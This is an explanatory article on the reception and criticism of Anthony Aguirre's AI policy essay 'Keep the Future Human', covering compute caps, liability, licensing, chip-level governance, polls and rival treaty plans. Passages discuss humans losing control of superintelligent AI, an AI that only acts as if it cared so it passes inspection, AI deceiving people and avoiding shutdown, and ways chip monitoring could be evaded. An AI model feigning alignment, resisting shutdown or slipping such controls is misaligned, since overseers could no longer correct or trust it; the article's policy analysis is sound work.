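# Reception and criticism of Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human"

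## What the essay proposes and how it was promoted

"Keep the Future Human" is an essay on AI policy that the physicist Anthony Aguirre published in March 2025. Aguirre asks governments to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and to promote AI tools that people can control instead. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people and their organisations at nearly every cognitive task. Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has worked mostly on cosmology and gravitation. He is also a co-founder and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

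### From "Close the Gates" to "Keep the Future Human"

Aguirre posted a first version of "Keep the Future Human" to the preprint server arXiv in November 2023 under the title "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future", and he revised it during 2024. He dropped the old title but kept the phrase "Closing the Gates", which he uses to mean preventing AGI and superintelligence by law, liability and limits on computation.

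The 2024 proposal was simpler than the final one. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) started from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed about 10^25 FLOP to train (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer) and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does. He wanted a hard, indefinite limit on both quantities at roughly those levels. He left the exact values open, though he worked through the case of 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s in a footnote. He argued for stopping there because nobody knows where the danger begins. It might begin with the next generation of models or the one after, and he expected the race to get harder to interrupt with each step.

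An earlier version of the essay stated that no model could reason formally and reliably through many steps. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview could do this, and Aguirre added a note correcting the claim.

In 2024 Aguirre avoided the term AGI, preferring "superhuman general-purpose AI", because he expected steady improvement and no single breakthrough that would deserve its own name. In the edition of 5 March 2025 he adopted the term and gave it his own definition. The larger change was to the purpose of the limits on computation, which had been the foundation of the 2024 plan. By March 2025 Aguirre was calling them "a somewhat blunt tool" that, unless set quite low, would probably not stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. So he raised the limits a long way, to a level meant to block superintelligence, and relied on liability law and licensing to hold back AGI.

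The diplomatic plan also changed, though both versions begin with a US pause on the largest training runs. In the 2024 version, the pause was indefinite and the plan led to a new United Nations agency. In the 2025 version, the United States could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow, and the agency was modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### AGI, power and tools

Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves the term for systems that are strong in all three at once. In an appendix Aguirre sets out a test for each:

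- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so. A trading bot qualifies; GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality:** the system has a wide scope, performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does not.
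- **Intelligence:** the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and for a general system that means a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies and GPT-4 does not.

The first test depends heavily on the word "easily". Aguirre's 2024 draft noted that developers can turn language models into agents by wrapping other software around them. In the 2025 text, he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The boundary of AGI is therefore least certain for systems that already have the other two properties.

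His main claim about AGI is that it would absorb power instead of granting it. A company or government that builds AGI expects to command it, but Aguirre thinks the builder would end up with less control than before. The 2024 draft describes four ways this would happen. First, nobody knows how to make a system reliably care about what people want, as opposed to acting as if it did. Second, a system that did care would refuse harmful orders, so a fully benevolent AI could not also be fully obedient. Chatbots that decline to help mix a poison are an early and welcome example. Third, even if the system were obedient, firms and armies that handed it their strategy could not follow its reasoning, and would find it very hard to take back control once their competitors had done the same. Fourth, rival states would see a perfectly loyal AGI in one country's hands as a threat to their existence and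 would try to steal or destroy it.

Only the first of these depends on alignment, the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. A critic who expects engineers to solve alignment would still need to answer the other three.

Instead of AGI, Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", systems that stay under meaningful human control because they lack, or are limited in, at least one of the three properties. The safest have only one, like a bidding bot for auctions or a small language model. Systems with two are more useful but would take major effort to manage. By meaningful control he means that people make the important decisions themselves and that any autonomy comes with a guarantee, which consists of a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He thinks the strongest guarantees would come from mathematical proof that a program has a given property,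 such as that a human can always shut it down.

Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. Cures for disease would arrive later than they might with AGI, a delay he calls "a real cost". He asks whether society could manage even the tools, and answers "a clear...maybe".

### The four measures

AGI is "not inevitable", writes Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, the chapter that holds his policy proposals. There are four of them.

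The first is an accounting system for compute, the computation used to train and run AI. A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, would set the rules for counting it. Developers would then report the totals for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equated the second figure very roughly to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of its newer B200s, worth about $5 million. At first, developers could submit good-faith quarterly estimates, but later each output of a model would carry a cryptographically certified total. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded before the essay appeared, had set a partial precedent by requiring registration above 10^26 FLOP.

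Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model whose outputs helped to train a smaller one. He excludes computation spent on trial models that a human looked at and threw away.

Second, the essay proposes hard legal limits on compute of 10^27 FLOP for the total that goes into any output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate of operation. Governments could adjust these starting values, each of which is a hundred times the corresponding reporting threshold. In March 2025 the cap on total compute was higher than the total for any existing system and fifty to a hundred times the estimate for GPT-4. The speed cap is looser still, at ten thousand times the figure in the 2024 footnote, which Aguirre had tied to the pace of human thought so that people could keep up with what a system was doing. Verification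 would rely on the few firms that make advanced chips and on security features in the chips.

The third measure is liability. Aguirre wants developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems to be strictly liable for harm, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault as they do under ordinary negligence law. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product would be liable and the companies would settle their shares among themselves. It would cover those who build and host the models, but not end users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to halt.

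Under a safe harbor, a developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system is weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe and controllable, or small, meaning at most a tenth of the caps. Aguirre likes the liability measure because it could be enacted quickly. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could clarify the rules for the riskiest systems before anyone has written detailed technical standards.

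The last measure is licensing by a regulator, probably a new one. Much of it turns on safety cases, which are documented arguments by a developer, open to independent audit, that a system's risks stay below a set level. Aguirre sorts systems into five tiers:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
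| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

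Only the top tier is an outright ban. Aguirre describes the whole package as a prohibition on "full AGI and superintelligence", but tier 3 would allow AGI from any developer who can prove that it is safe. He expects, and hopes, that companies whose own leaders are at risk won't build AGI until they can prove this. People who call the plan a ban on AGI are therefore describing the effect he hopes for more than the wording of the rules.

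### Promotion

The essay has its own website, Keep The Future Human, under FLI's copyright. The web edition has ten chapters and a stated reading time of two to three hours. The site also offers a ten-minute executive summary and an interactive summary. The home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, summarizes the four measures and carries three endorsements. It also advertises "Control Inversion", a later essay in which Aguirre returns to the claim that AGI would absorb power. He has also discussed "Keep the Future Human" in several long interviews.

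The most expensive piece of publicity was a creative contest, which FLI launched on 3 September 2025. Entrants had until 30 November to submit a piece of digital media that took no more than twenty minutes to enjoy, and the organisers planned to announce the results in mid-December. The contest offered five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500, for a total of up to $112,500. Winners would also receive a limited-edition paperback of the essay and a hoodie, T-shirt or cap. Anyone who referred another entrant earned a $30 Amazon voucher once that person submitted a sincere entry. Suggested entries included a video essay, a strategy game about superintelligence and a plank for a party platform. An effective altruism opportunities board also listed the contest, under the title *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*.

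Aguirre and colleagues at FLI judged the entries. Their first criterion was whether a piece engaged with the essay's ideas and helped spread them, so the entries are weak evidence of what independent readers thought.

The reach of this promotion is hard to judge. In January 2026 the contest page still showed the text from before the results, and searches found no count of entries or list of winners. The home page gives no figures for readers or downloads. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's previous contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, drew more than 180 submissions in 2024, and the institute published that number along with the winners. Aguirre judged that contest too, according to the press text in FAD Magazine.

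In the acknowledgements of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that the essay reflects his opinions and is not FLI's official position, "though they are compatible". That phrase is missing from the disclaimer in the 2024 draft. The people he thanks for comments include Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who founded FLI with him. Given the copyright line, the prize money and the judging panel, it seems fair to treat the essay as a personal text that FLI chose to campaign for. Critics who attribute every detail of it to FLI go too far, but the campaign selected the endorsements on the website as promotional material.

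### Direct responses and general arguments

There are few direct responses to "Keep the Future Human", meaning endorsements, criticisms or questions addressed to the essay or put to Aguirre about it. Searches found endorsements and interviews, but no detailed written rebuttal and no review in a major newspaper. The general debate over compute limits and pauses in AI development is much larger, and arguments from it that don't refer to Aguirre's proposals could easily be misrepresented as criticism of him.

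Some of those arguments do not address Aguirre's proposal. In a footnote, he says he would also endorse "A Narrow Path", a plan to channel all frontier AI development through one international body. His own proposal leaves development with the companies, so objections to that body do not apply to it. His rule for counting compute also includes the large model when a small model is trained on its outputs. The complaint that compute thresholds overlook such small models is fair only against rules that count just the final training run.

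Other objections do apply, and Aguirre raised one of them himself. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, and in image recognition the computation needed for a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the most capable AI systems follow the same trend, he wrote, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long".

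## Endorsements, and criticism from people who share Aguirre's fears

The three people who endorsed the essay on its website share Aguirre's worries about AGI. So does John Sherman, a podcaster who interviewed Aguirre and had a substantive criticism. One search of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people debate AI safety at length, found no replies to the essay, but it may have missed some.

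### The three endorsements

On the Keep the Future Human site, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, summarizes the essay. He says it argues that creating AGI is "suicidal", that people are doing it anyway because they expect enormous benefits, and that they can get those benefits without AGI, "so let's not".

The argument depends mostly on its third step, where Aguirre is more cautious than Russell, since he admits that cures would come later without AGI. Russell's first step also sounds more absolute than the essay's rules, which would let a developer build an AGI after proving it safe, though he may not mean it that absolutely. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press contact, Hardin (2026), quotes him describing a later FLI statement against superintelligence as "not a ban or even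 a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures from developers who themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. If he thinks of AGI in the same way, "suicidal" describes building it with today's methods.

Brad Carson, a former congressman and president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the plan "drives innovation and scientific progress" while keeping AI from threatening national security and public safety. He is replying to the usual criticism of FLI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say FLI's work will slow innovation and let China catch up. Carson's two-sentence endorsement disputes this without giving a reason.

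Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, calls the essay "the most actionable approach to AI". Of the three comments, his comes closest to judging the policies. It has some support, since a legislature could pass the liability measure quickly, but he doesn't name the approaches he is comparing the essay with.

FLI chose these quotations, and none of them mentions compute caps, liability or licensing. They are good evidence that well-known people share Aguirre's goal, but they give very little reason to think anyone outside FLI has checked whether the four measures would work.

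### Sherman's question about money

In 2025, John Sherman interviewed Aguirre in episode 62 of "For Humanity", Sherman's podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI. Sherman praised the campaign but asked why FLI, which had received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, was not spending more on reaching the public. He did not criticize the essay's argument.

The sum is about right. FLI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, record contributions of $670.5 million in 2021. The largest donor by far was the programmer Vitalik Buterin. But FLI could not spend all of that, because it lost about $214 million on sales of assets in 2021 and 2022. It recorded expenses of $379 million in 2022, more than twenty times its expenses in 2023. Only about $2 million of that went to salaries and executive pay, so the rest most likely went out as grants. By the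 end of 2024, FLI's own net assets were $5.1 million.

That figure makes FLI look poorer than it is. Part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, according to FLI's *Finances* page. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a separate nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. Those grants made up almost all of FLI's revenue that year. Lightcone probably holds the endowment, and if so, Sherman was right to assume that FLI could afford more.

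He was also right that outreach was a small part of the budget. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute spent just under $2 million on media and outreach, 11% of its roughly $17 million in total spending. In 2025 it spent three times as much on outreach, $5.8 million, but its total spending grew to $46.2 million, so the share rose only to 12.5%. Grants to other charities made up 58% of total spending. The prize money for the essay's creative contest was at most about 2% of the outreach spending.

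FLI changed course more clearly the next year. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign that started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It could cost up to $8 million, which is more than FLI spent on all its outreach in 2025.

Money can buy an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Sherman's advice might therefore have won the essay more readers. But views don't measure persuasion, and nobody has published figures on whether these videos changed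 anyone's mind about policy.

### A stricter plan

"A Narrow Path" proposes a single international body for frontier AI. This plan goes further than Aguirre's, and he says it would need more political will.

One country can begin Aguirre's plan on its own, but the stricter plan's single international developer can't exist until governments agree to create it and the companies give up their most valuable work. The stricter plan would, however, remove the competition between companies that Aguirre's leaves in place. Under his rules, each company would still gain by being the first to get an AGI past the regulator, so it would have a reason to press for an easy test.

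FLI's own polling gives some support to the international approach. When pollsters asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second and AI companies fourth. Choosing a decision-maker in a survey is very different from accepting a treaty, so this hardly refutes Aguirre's point about political will.

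### Alignment instead of a halt

Some people who write about AI risk would rather work on alignment than on stopping AGI. None of them mentions Aguirre's essay in the arguments below.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts from before 2025, Barnett makes an optimistic case that people can align AIs smarter than themselves. He argues that because judging work is usually easier than doing it, people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than they are is acting badly, and adjust its rewards in training. Once aligned, that AI can help them align a smarter one, which can help with the next, and he sees no level of intelligence at which this process must fail.

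Barnett and Aguirre disagree about what such judging can establish. Barnett would judge a system by its actions, but Aguirre worries about a system that only acts as if it cared about people. Such a system would pass the inspection and then help to judge its successor. The first link in Barnett's chain is therefore sound only if good behavior under close inspection is reliable evidence of good aims, and if it isn't, adding more links makes things worse.

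Even if Barnett's argument succeeded completely, Aguirre's objections about obedience, oversight and rival states would still stand. Barnett argues that AI can be safe, while much of Aguirre's case is about whether people would still be in charge.

Aguirre makes the same distinction in his replies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), he and the interviewer spent about ten minutes on the question "Why isn't alignment enough?". On Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre compared people trying to control a true superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors". He added that if anyone did build one, human survival would probably depend on its being aligned. So he accepts that alignment matters, but he regards it as what people would need after losing control, which he would prefer to avoid.

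Emmett Shear, whose company Softmax works on alignment, rejects that preference. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, he counts even a tool that people can control as a bad outcome. He thinks the only good outcome is a being that "actually cares about us". He also thinks that calling a machine a tool when it is a being would repeat the mistake people made about slaves.

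Shear's objection is harder for Aguirre than Barnett's, because it applies to the tools he wants as well as the AGI he opposes. It is weaker for a protein-folding program, which is difficult to see as a slave, than for a general assistant that talks like a person and takes on a person's work. Aguirre's rules would allow such an assistant if it had little autonomy and an approved safety case. In a May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he was still arguing for purpose-built tools under human control.

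### Signatures and polls

The essay's website calls the four measures "politically feasible". FLI has since gathered many signatures and commissioned two polls that seem to support this claim, but most of that evidence concerns something broader than the essay.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. One count on the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New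 Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed too.

Signing does not commit anyone to Aguirre's plan. The sentence omits AGI, which Aguirre also wants to hold back, and includes no means of enforcement. The signatories also don't all want the same future. In the press release, Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence" by finding designs that are incapable of harming people. For someone with that aim, a prohibition would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Aguirre doubts that people would keep control of superintelligence even if that research succeeded.

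The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which FLI also organised, comes closer to the essay. Its demands include criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. Russell, Lanier and Sherman endorsed it, as did Justin Bullock of Carson's organisation. The Project Liberty Institute also endorsed it, supporting its "animating vision", but wrote that some of the provisions on liability, a subject central to Aguirre's plan, would need more work.

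The better of the two polls for testing the essay is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI": autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. That is very nearly Aguirre's definition of AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% thought that nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted development to stop until someone had proved such systems safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the corresponding figures were 30% and 34%, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer is a publication whose publisher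 receives money from FLI, as it disclosed.)

These numbers fit the essay, since its rules would allow AGI only after such a proof. But FLI's leaders claimed more than the poll showed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who want it developed as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes undecided people and roughly 11% who would let companies build it through normal business processes. Aguirre said that FLI had asked "humanity" and that humanity found the current path unacceptable, but the poll surveyed 2,000 Americans.

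Respondents' views were also less settled than the headlines suggest. Clear majorities thought curing disease (83%), economic growth and other benefits were good reasons to build expert-level AI. Respondents could support several policies, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, but regulation "like software" was also among the three most popular options. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was their most popular choice, so some must have supported both.

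Bryson Gillette also found more concern among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do. About 79% of high scorers called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This is weaker support for Aguirre than it looks, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already worry about those things would tend to score higher.

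The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports the second poll, of 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Its main result is that 80% preferred a statement about AI's future that combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and accountability for companies. Only 10% preferred the alternative, fast progress with few rules. A voter who cared only about children's safety would have picked the first statement, so the 80% is weak evidence of what voters think about AGI. On a separate, more useful question, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence on the same conditions as FLI's October statement, and 9% disagreed.

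Other surveys show that the public wants regulation but is less alarmed than Aguirre. FLI's own report cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 69% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but only 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, against 38% who expected the reverse. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that US adults saw both risks and benefits in AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in research by the Seismic Foundation, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. People seem to agree that extinction is a good reason for caution when a pollster suggests it, but they seem to worry more about other things.

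Support for the essay's specific measures is uneven. In the February poll, 73% wanted developers and deployers to be legally liable for defects, misleading claims and inadequate safety controls, and 77% wanted independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems. Those results show support for the general direction of Aguirre's liability and licensing measures, though the liability question did not cover whether companies should pay when they were not at fault. FLI's summaries of the two polls include no question about limits on compute, the only part of the plan that bans anything outright.

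Americans also doubt that anyone will stop AGI. In the 2025 poll, 75% expected companies to develop expert-level AI, and only 15% thought something would prevent it.

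## Whether limits on computing power could be enforced between rivals

The compute caps are the only outright ban in Aguirre's plan, and they would have to bind governments that distrust each other. He has a strong case that one government could enforce them against companies, but it is much less certain that two rival governments could enforce them against each other. The objections below are general arguments rather than replies to his essay, except for those drawn from Aguirre's own concessions and interviews.

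### Chips that a regulator can locate and switch off

Software crosses borders at almost no cost, but AI chips are expensive and very hard to make, and powerful general AI needs a great many of them. Keep the Future Human compares these chips to enriched uranium. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that etch advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the hardware. A government that set a legal limit would need these few firms to cooperate, rather than everyone who writes AI software.

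Aguirre's rough conversions suggest that it would be hard to buy, house and power enough chips in secret to break the limits. Running at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or 10,000 of its newer B200s, costing about $500 million. Even that cluster would need almost four months to perform 10^27 operations. Real training runs get less out of each chip, so a violator would need more chips than these figures indicate.

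Aguirre also wants to build the limits into the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, as many phones already do, and use it to sign messages. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would check the messages and set the chip's permissions. He thinks existing AI chips have the hardware for a first version. Companies already use similar controls for commercial reasons. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel and IBM can unlock extra capacity in data-center machines.

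The key can be used to check where a chip is. A station sends the chip a message and measures the time t until the signed reply arrives. Because the signal must travel there and back no faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km. (Aguirre's footnote leaves out the return trip, so its limit is correct but twice as large as it needs to be.) Several stations together can narrow down the position. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. However, the test locates the key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

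Under metering, the governor licenses a certain amount of training or use. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops until new permission arrives. If the amounts are small, the governor can turn a model off by not renewing the license. Another lock would let a chip connect only to chips on an approved list. This would limit the size of a cluster, because training a large model requires very fast links between chips.

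Aguirre adds that a chip could require signatures from several governors, say three out of five, so that no single company or country controls whether it runs. If the United States and China were the only governors and a chip needed both signatures, either government could shut down the other country's data centers. If it needed only one, each country could license its own chips. Neutral governors would solve both problems, but it isn't obvious whom both sides would trust.

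### A cap that has to keep falling

Aguirre concedes that the caps will get harder to maintain. He cites a study in which the hardware cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. A fixed cap would therefore apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. Algorithms also improve, and he mentions a 2.5-fold yearly gain in image recognition from the same study.

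If the best general systems improved at that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.5^5, or about 98, in five years. To hold capability still, the cap would have to drop from 10^27 to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 needed. That is also Aguirre's reporting threshold, so models that developers only had to report in the first year would be illegal by the sixth.

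The true rate may be higher. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate the cap would reach 10^25 in just over four years. After five it would be near 4 × 10^24, about the compute they give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Progress also comes in jumps, which are harder for a regulator to plan for than a steady decline and could suddenly leave the cap too high. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once.

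The gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms also multiply. As an illustration, if both of Aguirre's trends held for five years, less than $1 million worth of chips would do what $500 million worth did at the start, and a cluster at that price would be far easier to hide.

Aguirre answers that the caps can be adjusted and would buy time. In a July 2025 interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI*, he accepted that algorithms would get more efficient but found it hard to imagine "arbitrarily powerful AI systems" without far more compute. He therefore defends the cap as an obstacle to superintelligence, even if AI keeps improving under it. This defense is reasonable if superintelligence needs much more compute than AGI. But the cap would protect less than he hopes if AGI can make itself much smarter by finding better algorithms, as he fears in the essay.

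No model had reached the starting limit of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, but outsiders can't easily tell when one does because developers publish so little. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates of training compute for only some of the notable models they compared. If a company has already passed the limit, governments would have to roll back an existing model, and Aguirre warns that this is exceedingly difficult once a system is deployed.

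### Reasoning models

Starting with OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. This moves compute from training to use, so a limit on training alone would not cover it. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2025, Aguirre and the interviewer discussed monitoring training runs and whether reasoning models undermine compute governance. In the July interview, he said that limits should cover both training and use, and that auditors could verify how much compute had gone into a model.

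His rules cover both, but loosely. By the estimates in his 2024 draft, a system at the speed cap could run at least 10,000 copies of GPT-4, each handling text as fast as a person does. Compute spent on an answer also counts toward the 10^27 total, but a model that had used half its allowance in training could spend the other half on a single problem, which would take about two months at top speed.

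Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that the cap is mainly a backstop. He would rely first on safety standards and then on liability. This makes sense within one country, where a reasoning model that stayed under the cap would still face the other rules. It makes less sense between rivals because an American court can't do much about a Chinese state laboratory, which leaves the cap as the main defense. Aguirre likes compute as a basis for treaties because governments can agree on a number without arguing over definitions. He is right about that, although the number they agree on could be too high.

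### Surveillance and state control

Aguirre expects complaints about privacy and surveillance. He replies that only a few companies would face requirements, that the monitors would receive usage records but no access to data or models, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. He also admits that, within a country, the plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He considers this much safer than a merger of AI companies with national governments, which would nationalize the most powerful AI. This comparison will persuade people who expect such a merger, but it will do little to persuade people who want neither.

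Scher and colleagues face the same complaint about their plan and answer it differently. They accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which they consider a much greater risk of tyranny. Aguirre can make only limited use of this argument, because it assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence and he thinks nobody could.

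### A draft treaty with lower limits

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. They list Aguirre's essay among the proposals to prevent superintelligence, but they present a rival plan and do not review his. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other powerful states could join.

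| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Over 10^27 FLOP in total, or 10^20 FLOP/s | Training runs over 10^24 FLOP |
| Supervised | Reports above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Approval and monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| Existing chips | Legal limits, chip locks and usage records | Agencies locate them; groups larger than 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
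| Research on algorithms | No general ban | Ban on work that advances toward superintelligence |

The treaty's ban begins at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, which is a tenth of the level at which he would first ask for a report. Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Aguirre gave the same reason in 2024 for proposing much lower limits, which he later raised.

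The arithmetic supports Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips, extreme as the limit looks. At Aguirre's rough rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden group of that size could do little harm in the near term. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of all 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to start looking at ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think inspecting those would be wrong even if it were possible. They would instead restrict research that makes algorithms more efficient, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would let governments monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

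Aguirre's figures lead to the same difficulty. A government that caps compute must either keep lowering the cap, slow the research, or accept that capabilities will rise. Aguirre chooses to lower the cap as necessary, which avoids restricting scientists but makes the inspectors' work harder every year.

The two plans disagree most sharply about the chips already in use. Aguirre writes that verification would need only a handful of large companies and no intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can't verify how someone uses a chip unless they know where it is, and that an owner could refuse to install new firmware. Each country would suspect the other of hiding chips, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to trace chips through sales records and power consumption, and inspectors to visit suspicious sites and have continuing physical access to chips. If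 they are right, cooperation from a few companies would be enough to enforce a national law but not to reassure a rival.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They also acknowledge that a country that kept its chips could break the agreement before others had time to respond. The plan has no speed cap, because controlling the use of models would require more invasive measures. Aguirre's rules are therefore more complete on reasoning models. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

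### Whether China would stop

Critics of proposals like these often object that China would carry on developing AI. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* could think of no reason why China would accept "yielding". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause, which the United States could lift if other countries refused to follow. By that estimate, it would have about six months to persuade China before losing its lead.

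Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that the American and Chinese governments must each decide, independently and for selfish reasons, that they don't want AI they can't control. Each would then stop its own companies from building it, and together they would stop everyone else. In the essay he describes the contest as "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". He also points out that if humanity lost control, the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China too.

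"Control Inversion" extends this argument. It defines control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre gives three reasons why people would lose these abilities with a superintelligent system. First, they would be trying to control a faster and better strategist. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and deeply for them to direct, and he compares their position to that of a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of everyone else in the company. Third, competition pushes companies and governments to hand over decisions before they have reliable controls. The first to build superintelligence would therefore control it only briefly, if at all.

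Import AI, a newsletter whose writer works at Anthropic, responded that "Control Inversion" "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety". This praises the paper's diagnosis. Aguirre advocates no policy in the paper, and he allows that formally verified systems, built with extreme care, might in theory lead to a superintelligence that people control. A confident government could take this as a reason to build one carefully before its rival builds one carelessly. The argument from self-interest works only if leaders think their own chance of success is very small.

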